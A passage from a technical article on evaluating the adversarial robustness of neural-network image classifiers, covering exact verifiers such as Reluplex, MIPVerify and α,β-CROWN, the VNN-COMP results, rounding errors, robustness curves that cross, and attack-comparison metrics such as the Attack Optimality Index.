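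When the attack did badly for one target label, it often did badly for the same image's other target labels. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent started in the wrong direction for most targets and ended in a poor local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first took a small step from the image towards the closest adversarial example, gradient descent reached that example much more often. With only ten images, one or two such cases can shift the average error, so the close match between the two networks may be partly luck.

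Because the errors were similar before and after training, Carlini and colleagues conclude that training did not overfit to an attack. But on the collapsed networks described above, FGSM became much weaker, so its errors before and after training did not match.

Defensive distillation is another case where the errors did not cancel. It trains a second network to reproduce the first network's output probabilities, after dividing the scores by a constant called the temperature. The division is left out at test time, so training at a temperature of 100 makes the scores about 100 times larger than usual. The probabilities are then so close to 0 and 1 that most gradients round to zero, and attacks that follow them make no progress. The developers of the defense had reported that an older attack's success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 0.5% at 100.

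Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the scores instead of the probabilities, and it succeeded on every image. On MNIST with random target labels, the mean ℓ∞ distance was 0.16 without distillation and 0.18 with it. They found no relation between the distillation temperature and the mean ℓ2 distance. Distillation greatly weakened the older attack but made the network at most slightly more robust.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Against such a defense, an attack that barely succeeds may find an adversarial example many times farther away than the nearest one.

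*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) later found stable attack errors on a larger sample. It compared exact ℓ∞ distances with the best result from a pool of seven attacks on 2,241 MNIST images. The nine networks were small, some with ordinary training and some with two kinds of adversarial training. The attack distances were 4.1% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. If the attacks overestimate one network's distance by 2% and another's by 6%, the ratio of the two distances is off by about 4%.

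Marro and Lombardi also fitted a straight line that predicts the exact distance from the attack distance, and it explained 99% of the variation on average. They point out that an attack that always overestimates by 10% would be as good as an exact one for many purposes, since one can correct for the error. But estimating the correction requires exact distances on the same kind of network, and they warn that their results may not hold for other defenses.

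### What the timeouts do to the average

The factor of 4.2 comes from 35 of the 90 pairs, and these 35 are not a random sample. On the original network, the search finished for only 38 pairs, whose mean distance was 0.038. The other 52 had a mean best known distance of about 0.078, twice as large.

Small distances are easier to solve because Reluplex searches a smaller region, in which fewer units can switch between active and inactive. In one robustness test by Katz and colleagues on a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, proving that no adversarial example existed took 6 seconds at a size of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Counting only solved pairs therefore favours those that started close to the decision boundary.

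The effect is larger if we compare solved pairs without matching them. The mean is 0.038 for the 38 pairs solved on the original network and 0.193 for the 81 solved on the adversarially trained one. That would be a factor of 5.1, but 46 of the 81 were never solved on the original network. In ℓ1, the same comparison gives a factor of 3.7 (from 1.731 to 6.36), while the best known distances over all 90 pairs rose by only 8.5%. Almost all of the apparent ℓ1 gain arises because the verifier solved different sets of pairs on the two networks. Carlini and colleagues left ℓ1 out of their evaluation of the defense because they had solved only six pairs on the original network.

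Over all 90 pairs, the mean of the best known ℓ∞ distances rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3. Including every pair removes the selection but mixes proven minimal distances with upper bounds. On the original network, 52 of the 90 distances are only upper bounds, compared with nine on the adversarially trained one. The mean before training is therefore probably more inflated, which would make 3.3 too low. The attack distances are all computed the same way, and their mean rose by a factor of 3.5, from 0.063 to 0.219. This is the better estimate if the attack's errors on the two networks are as similar for the unsolved pairs as for the solved ones.

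The published averages are also enough to prove a gain without this assumption. In the worst case, the nine unsolved distances on the adversarially trained network are all zero, and the mean over all 90 pairs is still 81 × 0.193 / 90 ≈ 0.174. On the original network, the true mean can't exceed 0.061. The mean targeted distance therefore rose by a factor of at least 2.8, even after allowing for rounding and the precision of the search. The opposite extreme gives only a loose upper limit of about 13. For ℓ1, the same calculation gives a mean of at least 4.5 after training and at most 7.5 before, so it proves neither a gain nor a loss.

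The selection also affects the size of the gain. The 35 pairs solved for both networks started from smaller distances than the other 55, so their distance grew by a larger factor but a smaller absolute amount. It rose by 0.126, while the best known distance on the other 55 rose by about 0.152, from 0.075 to 0.227.

The search finished for more pairs on the adversarially trained network than on the other network, with 81 against 38 in ℓ∞ and 64 against six in ℓ1. The reason is unclear, since the larger distances on this network should have made the search slower. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the adversarially trained network makes less use of the nonlinearity of its ReLUs. They counted how many units switch between active and inactive from the original image to the adversarial example, but found no statistically significant difference between the networks. The explanation may still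 be right, because this count compares only two points, while the verifier's work depends on how many units could switch anywhere in the region it searches.

Better verifiers reduce this problem but don't always remove it. Marro and Lombardi excluded an average of 12% of their MNIST examples because the solver had not proved that its answer was optimal.

### Target labels and whole images

All of these distances are targeted, while an image's untargeted distance is the smallest of its nine targeted distances. A fall for one label lowers the untargeted distance only if the new distance is below the image's previous smallest. Suppose an image of a 7 is 0.030 from the label 1, 0.050 from the label 9, and further from all other labels. Training raises the first distance to 0.140 and lowers the second to 0.044. The pair with the label 9 counts as a 12% loss, but the untargeted distance has risen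 from 0.030 to 0.044. If the distance to the label 9 had instead fallen to 0.025, the image would have become less robust to an untargeted attack too.

So the seven losses do not show that a fifth of the images became less robust. They may come from a few images or many, and some or all of those images may have become more robust overall. Likewise, the 28 gains do not show that four-fifths of the images became more robust.

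To settle the question for an image, it is enough to know the smallest of the nine labels' distances exactly and to prove that the other eight are no smaller. Asking the verifier whether any perturbation within a given size can produce a wrong label would also give the untargeted distance directly.

The gap between targeted and untargeted averages depends on the network. On the larger MNIST network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, the mean ℓ∞ distance was 0.13 for the easiest target label, 0.16 for a random one and 0.23 for the hardest. A mean over all labels therefore overstates the perturbation that an untargeted attacker needs, but the ratio of mean distances before and after training can still be about right if the distance for the easiest label grows by a similar factor to the rest.

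### The claim of a first proof and the choice of images

Carlini and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their result is the first proof that a defense increased robustness. The claim is well supported for the pairs of images and labels they solved. Unless Reluplex made rounding errors, no future attack on these two networks can find a perturbation more than 0.001 smaller for those pairs.

The researchers say that their results hold only for the networks and inputs they tested, and offer them as an indication of how well the attack and the defense work. Because some distances fell, they also recommend evaluating defenses on a large set of points. They leave open how to choose a set that represents the network's behaviour well.

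According to the 2017 study, exact distances can estimate the robustness of a whole network if the inputs come from a distribution that represents the real world. Ten arbitrarily chosen digits are a very small sample, and the timeouts then removed the pairs that were harder to verify. A larger random sample would reduce the first problem, but fixing the second would require a verifier that could finish nearly every search. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) soon reported a complete verifier two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex in ℓ∞.

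## Exact distances for whole test sets

The 2017 study could not solve most of its pairs on the original network. Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake developed the faster verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* and ran it on all 10,000 MNIST test images. For every image on several networks, it either proved robustness at the chosen perturbation size or found an adversarial example.

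Tjeng and colleagues' program, MIPVerify, turns the network into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Good solvers for such problems already existed, and the team used a commercial one, Gurobi.

### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

Most of a ReLU network is linear and goes into the program unchanged. The ReLUs need extra work. Take a ReLU with input z and output y = max(z, 0), and suppose we know that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

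y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  y ≤ u·a

In the inactive case, a = 0 and the last inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. Since y ≥ z, z is then at most 0. In the active case, a = 1 and the third inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y must equal z, and z can't be negative. In each case the remaining upper limit on y has no effect, because z always lies between l and u.

The solver can then search for a perturbation of size at most ε that gives a wrong label, or prove that none exists. Doing this for every test image gives the exact robust accuracy at ε, which is one point on the robustness curve. The solver can also find the smallest perturbation that gives a wrong label, whose size is the minimal adversarial distance.

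A network with one input and one ReLU shows how computing an exact distance differs from running a gradient attack. The input x lies between 0 and 1, the score is 0.5 − ReLU(2x − 1), and the classifier is correct while the score is positive. At x = 0.2, the ReLU's input is −0.6, so its output is 0 and the score is 0.5. A small change to x leaves the score at 0.5, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts at this input has no direction to follow.

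The solver only has to consider two cases:

1. If a = 0, the ReLU outputs 0 and the score is 0.5 for every allowed x. There is no adversarial example in this case.
2. If a = 1, the ReLU outputs 2x − 1 and the score is 1.5 − 2x, which reaches zero at x = 0.75.

The boundary is therefore at 0.75, and the minimal adversarial distance is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55.

PGD with a random start can find this boundary, but only if it starts where the gradient is nonzero. At ε = 0.6, the allowed inputs run from 0 to 0.8 and the gradient is nonzero only above 0.5, so a uniformly random start has a 37.5% chance of landing in that region.

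### Why tight bounds save time

A network with many ReLUs has too many combinations of active and inactive units for the solver to try them all, so it uses a procedure called branch and bound. It first lets each binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This relaxed problem allows every solution that the original allows, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true distance. If the bound isn't good enough, the solver picks a unit, fixes its a at 0 and then at 1, and solves both smaller problems.

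In the example, z = 2x − 1 ranges from l = −1 to u = 1. The relaxed inequalities allow y to be as large as (z + 1)/2, which equals x. The label is wrong only if y ≥ 0.5, so under the relaxation x must be at least 0.5, which gives a lower bound of 0.3 on the distance. Branching once raises this bound to the exact distance, 0.55.

Suppose we had used the looser bounds l = −10 and u = 10. They are valid, but they let y be as large as x + 4.5. The relaxed problem then has a solution at the original image, so the lower bound on the distance is zero. In a large network, relaxations this weak make the solver branch on many more units.

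Tight bounds can also remove a binary variable. To check whether the example is robust at ε = 0.2, we only need to consider x between 0 and 0.4, where the ReLU's input lies between −1 and −0.2. The unit is always inactive in this range, so the solver has nothing to branch on.

Computing the bounds takes time too. Interval arithmetic is fast, but it treats a unit's inputs as if they could vary independently. If two units both output x, with x between 0 and 0.4, and a third subtracts one from the other, interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4, although the result is always 0. Linear programming accounts for the shared input but is slower. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programming only for units that could still be either active or inactive.

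They tested the value of these steps by removing them one at a time, using a small convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs and a perturbation size of 0.1.

| Version of the verifier | Mean time per image | Images timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.5 s | 0% |
| Linear programming for all bounds | 7.8 s | 0% |
| Bounds computed over all valid images, not only those within ε | 58 s | 0.47% |
| The larger of −l and u used as the limit in both directions | 4,598 s | 3.0% |

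Solving time depends less on the number of ReLUs than on how many remain undecided after this step, which depends on how the network was trained. The network in the table was trained to minimize a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss (certified training), and on average 121 of its ReLUs were undecided. A network with the same architecture but PGD adversarial training had 546 undecided ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. A third network, with certified training and ten times as many ReLUs, took 46 seconds.

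### Exact and bracketed error rates

The next table gives results on full test sets. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, so it includes images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation. Tjeng and colleagues limited the solver to 20 minutes per image. Where some images timed out, the last column gives a range.

| Data and network | Training | ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Robust error |
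|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% to 7.21% |
| MNIST, fully connected | adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% to 50.20% |
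| CIFAR-10, residual network | certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% to 77.60% |

For the first and third networks, a run over all 10,000 images took about ten hours on eight processors, roughly as long as training on one graphics processor. The residual network has 107,496 ReLUs, over a thousand times as many as the network in the 2017 study, but the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images.

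The first two rows compare two training methods on the same architecture. Under PGD the networks look equally robust (4.11% and 4.10% error). Certified training looks much better by the verifier's upper bounds on the share of vulnerable images, which are 4.38% for certified training and 7.21% for adversarial training. But the certified network's exact error of 4.38% lies inside the other network's range, so the two-bound test doesn't determine which is more robust. The table also contains no undefended network, so it can't prove a gain over ordinary training.

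A further experiment shows that a network can become easier to verify without becoming more robust. Tjeng and colleagues took an MNIST network with 500 hidden units and a robust error between 14.36% and 30.81%. They set to zero the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second, and rescaled the rest. The upper limit on the robust error fell to 18.26%, so certified accuracy rose by more than 12 percentage points. But the lower limit rose to 15.03%, because the verifier found adversarial examples for more images. Most of the apparent improvement came from a drop in timeouts, from 16% of images to 3%.

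### How close attacks come to the exact results

In the table above, PGD misses few adversarial examples at ε = 0.1 and many at 0.4. Counting only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable ones in the first row and 43% in the fourth. (The two networks have the same architecture, but each was trained for its own perturbation size.)

To find out which images PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by their exact minimal distance. PGD with one random start almost always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. They suggest that fewer starting points lead to an adversarial example when the nearest one is far away, much as in the one-input example above.

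PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger perturbations, even among images with the same minimal distance. So its errors may not cancel when we compare two networks, and it can overstate the gain from training for larger perturbations. They add that one could exploit this by training a network so that many distances end up just below ε, which would make it look robust under PGD while it was still vulnerable.

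Marro and Lombardi compared distances instead of error rates and found much smaller errors. Their exact values also come from MIPVerify. Besides the MNIST images described above, they tested 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, where the distance found by the best of seven attacks was 2.2% too high on average. The attack distance was within one brightness step (1/255) of the exact distance for 98% of the CIFAR-10 results and 80% of the MNIST results.

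A faster version of the attacks did about as well, with average errors of 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10. It took about eight hours on a desktop computer. The main experiment, with stronger attacks and the exact solver, used about 45,000 processor-core hours.

A small error in distance can still cause a large error in robust accuracy. Suppose an attack overestimates every distance by 4%. At ε = 0.4, it misses every image with a distance between about 0.385 and 0.4. The measured accuracy is almost right if few images fall in this band, but much too high if training has pushed many distances to just below 0.4. The comparison with PGD is also not quite fair, since with seven attacks, one can succeed where another fails.

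The good agreement comes from small networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. Even with ordinary training, none of the CIFAR-10 networks classified more than 56% of images correctly. MIPVerify also failed to prove its answer optimal for 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples, which Marro and Lombardi left out. If attacks do worse on examples that are hard for the solver, the true average error is higher.

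### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

The leading complete verifier in 2026, α,β-CROWN, also uses branch and bound, but it gets most of its bounds without a general-purpose solver. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. In the one-input example, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, as in the relaxed program. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope from 0 to 1. The verifier carries these linear bounds through all layers to get a lower bound on the correct class's margin.

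The α in the name refers to the adjustable slopes, which the program tunes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. If the bound is positive, the image is robust. Otherwise, the program splits an undecided ReLU into its active and inactive cases and repeats the calculation for each. β-CROWN adds the condition for each case, that the unit's input is positive or negative, to the same calculation. All of this is matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. For smaller networks, the program can still use the mixed-integer encoding, with its own tighter bounds.

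*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent addition, Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that cannot contain an adversarial example. Its developers report that it more than halved the time they needed to verify the stability of neural network controllers.

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which the organizers run all verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first of seven tools, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

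It won again in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The 94% does not measure the share of ordinary test images that a verifier can settle, because proposers choose the tasks and some proposers remove images that are too easy. Six networks that Konstantin Kaulen proposed for the 2026 competition give a better indication. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, assuming that α,β-CROWN settled all other images.

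| Data and ε | Network | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6% to 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.8% to 30.2% |
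| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.4% to 32.4% |

At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide network's, but the wide network may still be more robust because their ranges overlap. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so none of these results proves which network is more robust. All six networks had certified training, which tends to make verification easier.

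### Network sizes within reach

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to which networks a complete verifier can handle. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 194 tasks in a benchmark of networks for computer systems, some with 37 million parameters. But these networks have at most 308 inputs that can vary, whereas a small colour image has 3,072.

Verifying image classifiers is practical only up to a few million parameters, and only for small perturbations. One benchmark uses two residual networks for CIFAR-100, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 160 of the 200 tasks, with 100 seconds for each. The benchmark leaves out images that a simple bound can verify, so α,β-CROWN would probably solve a larger share of ordinary test images. The largest network in the competition is VGGNet-16, from 2014, with 138 million parameters. Its benchmark has only 18 tasks, and in some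 of them only a single pixel may change.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operations. The competition's vision transformer benchmark has two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team reduced them to two or three layers and replaced one type of normalization to make verification feasible. The classifiers label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the perturbation size is just 1/255.

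The competition also has a text benchmark, in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses 30 such numbers to sort the sentence into one of two classes. The proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model. Full-size vision transformers and language models with billions of parameters are far larger than the image and text classifiers in these benchmarks, so claims about their robustness to small perturbations have to rely on attacks or weaker guarantees.

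### When rounding makes a proof wrong

Szász and colleagues showed that a proof in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network. Deployed networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cannot represent 16,777,217, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. A program that computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right therefore gets 0, while one that does the subtraction first gets 1. If this sum were the margin of the correct class, a proof in exact arithmetic would show that the class wins by 1, but the deployed network could compute a tie.

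Such large numbers are unusual in a network, and ordinary rounding errors are much smaller. But the margin is zero at the decision boundary, so even a tiny error can change the label of an input close to it. The error changes the measured distance more when the margin changes slowly near the boundary. In the one-input example, the score falls by 2 for each unit of x, so an error of 0.0001 in the score moves the boundary by 0.00005. If the score fell by 0.001 per unit, the same error would move the boundary by 0.1.

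As with Reluplex, the verifier's own calculations can contain rounding errors. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only on CPUs, not GPUs.

Whether an adversarial example is valid can also depend on the software that runs the network. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted adversarial examples that violated the task's conditions by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a network robust while another returned a counterexample, and both would count as correct.

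Since 2026, the perturbed input has to meet the conditions exactly. The organizers run the network on it with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using one fixed version makes the decision reproducible but doesn't show what a different program would compute.

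Bugs are another source of wrong proofs. One benchmark in the competition encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and another contains deliberately hidden adversarial examples that are hard to find with PGD. In the 2026 main track, the organizers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with 58 from nnenum and 94 from NeuralSAT. They eventually want to require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

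## Robustness curves that cross

Most of the verification results above give robust accuracy at a single perturbation size. But two classifiers' robustness curves can cross, so the one that is more robust at one size may be less robust at another. Risse and colleagues showed this in 2020 with five CIFAR-10 networks that shared a small convolutional architecture but were trained differently. The table gives the networks' robust error under PGD at three ℓ∞ perturbation sizes.

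| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Wong–Kolter robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Maximum-margin regularization with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Maximum-margin regularization for several norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The Wong–Kolter loss is a form of certified training. Maximum-margin regularization penalizes decision boundaries that pass close to the training images.

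At a perturbation size of 1/255, adversarial training has the lowest error and the Wong–Kolter loss has the third lowest. At 4/255, the Wong–Kolter loss is first and adversarial training is third. At 8/255, adversarial training is the least robust of the four defenses, and only ordinary training does worse. Papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use perturbation sizes up to about 10/255, so a paper could have reported any of these three rankings as its main result.

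The rankings change because the curves fall at different rates. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measures this with a flip rate, the share of inputs withstanding an attack of size ε₀ that fail at a larger size ε₁. We can compute it from two points on a curve as 1 − ρ(ε₁)/ρ(ε₀). Between 4/255 and 8/255, the accuracy of the adversarially trained network falls from 0.32 to 0.08, a flip rate of 75%. For the Wong–Kolter network it falls from 0.43 to 0.27, a flip rate of 37%.

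The 2026 paper also tested whether a score computed at the smaller size can predict the flip rate. For 40 networks and ℓ2 sizes of 0.10 and 0.15, the rank correlation between the score and the flip rate was 0.73, and it averaged 0.62 over ten pairs of sizes. Such a score helps to guess which curves will fall quickly, but it can't replace a measurement at the larger size.

All errors in the table come from an attack, so these crossings are good evidence that the true curves cross, but no proof. (Certified curves can cross too.)

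### Crossings with an undefended network

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, so a defended network's curve tends to start below an undefended network's and cross it at a small perturbation size. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) reports that, without an attack, an undefended CIFAR-10 network had 92.6% accuracy and a PGD-trained one had 87.3%. Under BIM, an attack much like PGD, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 0.0% at a perturbation size of 8/255, while the PGD-trained network's fell to 48.3%.

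The median attack distance was 0.002 for the undefended network and 0.030 for the other, so their attack curves must cross at a perturbation size of about 0.002 or less. That is about half a brightness step at most, and an ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so this crossing has little practical importance.

The curves for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and PGD training formed a second crossing. TRADES was more accurate at a perturbation size of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. At the usual 8/255 (about 0.031), TRADES had 56.8% accuracy under the BIM attack, compared with 48.3% for PGD training. Its median attack distance was also larger. Neither result showed that the order would reverse at larger perturbations, so Dong and colleagues advise researchers to report whole curves.

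Their attacks may have been too weak in places, since a few of their results suggest more robustness than the defenses' own papers had reported (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*).

### Two sets of thresholds, two winners

Risse and colleagues prove that no fixed list of thresholds (the perturbation sizes at which one measures robust accuracy) is reliable in general for comparing classifiers. For any two disjoint finite sets of positive thresholds, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier has lower robust error at every threshold in one set, and the second has lower robust error at every threshold in the other.

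The proof uses inputs that are single numbers. Suppose classifier A puts its boundary at −1 and classifier B at +1. Every input of class 0 lies to the left of −1 and every input of class 1 to the right of +1, so neither classifier makes errors without an attack. For perturbations smaller than 2, only inputs of class 0 can cross A's boundary, and only inputs of class 1 can cross B's. We can therefore choose the two curves separately by choosing where the inputs of each class lie.

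Let four inputs of class 0 lie at distances 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35 from A's boundary, and three inputs of class 1 at distances 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25 from B's. The lead then changes at every step:

| Perturbation size | Robust error of A | Robust error of B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1/7 | A |
| 0.2 | 2/7 | 1/7 | B |
| 0.3 | 2/7 | 3/7 | A |
| 0.4 | 4/7 | 3/7 | B |

Tests at only 0.1 and 0.3 would favor A, while tests at only 0.2 and 0.4 would favor B. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common in trained networks.

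At the time, few papers' results would have revealed a crossing. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single threshold, five for a handful, and only five for many. Three of those last five were about randomized smoothing, a defense whose proofs already give a separate distance for each input.

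A single threshold can also affect training. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for two networks trained with maximum-margin regularization and adversarial training at a perturbation size of 0.1, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Both curves change slope at about 0.1, and the researchers suggest the networks may have overfitted to that threshold. If training moves the decision boundary until most images lie just over 0.1 from it, robust accuracy at 0.1 is high, but an attacker using slightly larger perturbations succeeds on many of those images.

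The slope change may have a more benign explanation. The training objective doesn't penalize errors beyond 0.1, so it doesn't push the boundary further. In either case, accuracy at 0.1 alone would overstate how robust the network is at 0.11.

### Crossings in one norm but not in another

For a linear classifier, switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 distance multiplies every input's distance to the decision boundary by the same factor, so it only stretches the robustness curve. But the factor depends on the classifier's weights, so it usually differs between two classifiers.

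Suppose that classifier A uses one pixel and classifier B adds up two pixels with equal weights. A's distances are the same in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, while B's are √2 times as large in ℓ2. For two images, let the distances be:

| Classifier | ℓ∞ distances | ℓ2 distances |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.10 and 0.30 |
| B | 0.08 and 0.16 | 0.113 and 0.226 |

In ℓ∞, A is at least as robust as B at every perturbation size. In ℓ2, B is right on both images at size 0.105 and A on only one. At 0.25, A is still right on one image and B on neither, so the curves cross between these two sizes.

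When the decision boundary is curved, the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues constructed a classifier whose boundary is a parabola and placed every input at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it. The ℓ2 curve therefore drops from one to zero in a single step, but the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves fall in several steps because the inputs' distances vary in those norms.

Risse and colleagues also found such a disagreement on CIFAR-10. A network with maximum-margin regularization and adversarial training in ℓ2 was more robust than the one with regularization for several norms at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 2/255, but less robust at an ℓ2 size of 0.1. Both thresholds are common in the literature. The version trained for ℓ∞ did better in both norms than the network designed for all of them, so the norm used in training is not a reliable guide to robustness either.

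### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing evaluation at one threshold with whole curves in four norms. They draw the curves with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest successful perturbation instead of testing whether one exists at a given size.

Different attacks do best on different images, so Scionis and colleagues keep the best result for each image. The attack frontier is the curve that results from the distances

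d*(x) = min over attacks a in the pool of dₐ(x).

To rate a single attack, they compare its curve with the frontier. Let ε_min be the smallest size at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, Aₐ the area under the attack's curve from zero to ε_min, and A* the area under the frontier. The Attack Optimality Index is

AOI(a) = (ρ(0)·ε_min − Aₐ) / (ρ(0)·ε_min − A*).

The product ρ(0)·ε_min is the area for an attack that never succeeds within ε_min, so such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1. As an example, take four correctly classified images and a pool of two attacks:

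| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Here ε_min is 0.08 and the area under the frontier is 0.05. The area under the curve up to 0.08 is 0.055 for attack A and 0.06 for attack B. Attack A scores (0.08 − 0.055)/(0.08 − 0.05), or 83%, and attack B scores 67%. Running both and keeping the better result for each image scores 100%.

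The index comes from *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each attack could query the network at most 2,000 times per image, with each forward or backward pass counted as one query. No attack averaged 100%. The best ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 reached 97.6%, while FGSM, run at a range of sizes, reached 62.9%.

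Cinà and colleagues also found that an attack's score can depend on its implementation. One ℓ1 attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original version and 26% in another library, because the second version made five random starts by default and used up its queries before trying smaller perturbations. Two research groups could therefore draw quite different curves for the same network using nominally the same attack.

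### Comparison with AutoAttack

The usual alternative is AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses for its ranking of defenses. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and differ from each other in the loss they use. The third searches for small perturbations towards particular wrong labels. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients.

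Running the entire pool on every new defense would take too many queries, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller combinations. Their procedure starts with no attacks. At each step, it gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average AOI most per added query, until the budget is used up. They used budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

The researchers built the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each network and norm. The average AOI differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the combinations didn't overfit to the networks used to build them.

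The next table gives the number of held-out defenses on which the 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack. The last two columns use RobustBench's threshold for each dataset where RobustBench has one, and other standard perturbation sizes for the other datasets. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Norm | Whole curve (AOI) | Accuracy at the threshold | Mean difference in accuracy |
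|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The combination's advantage over AutoAttack is clearest in ℓ2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 3.0, while the combination left only 15.5%. In ℓ∞, the most studied norm, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at its threshold. It also adjusts its number of queries, from about 200 per image on fragile networks to about 7,000 on robust ones. AutoAttack offers no baseline for ℓ0.

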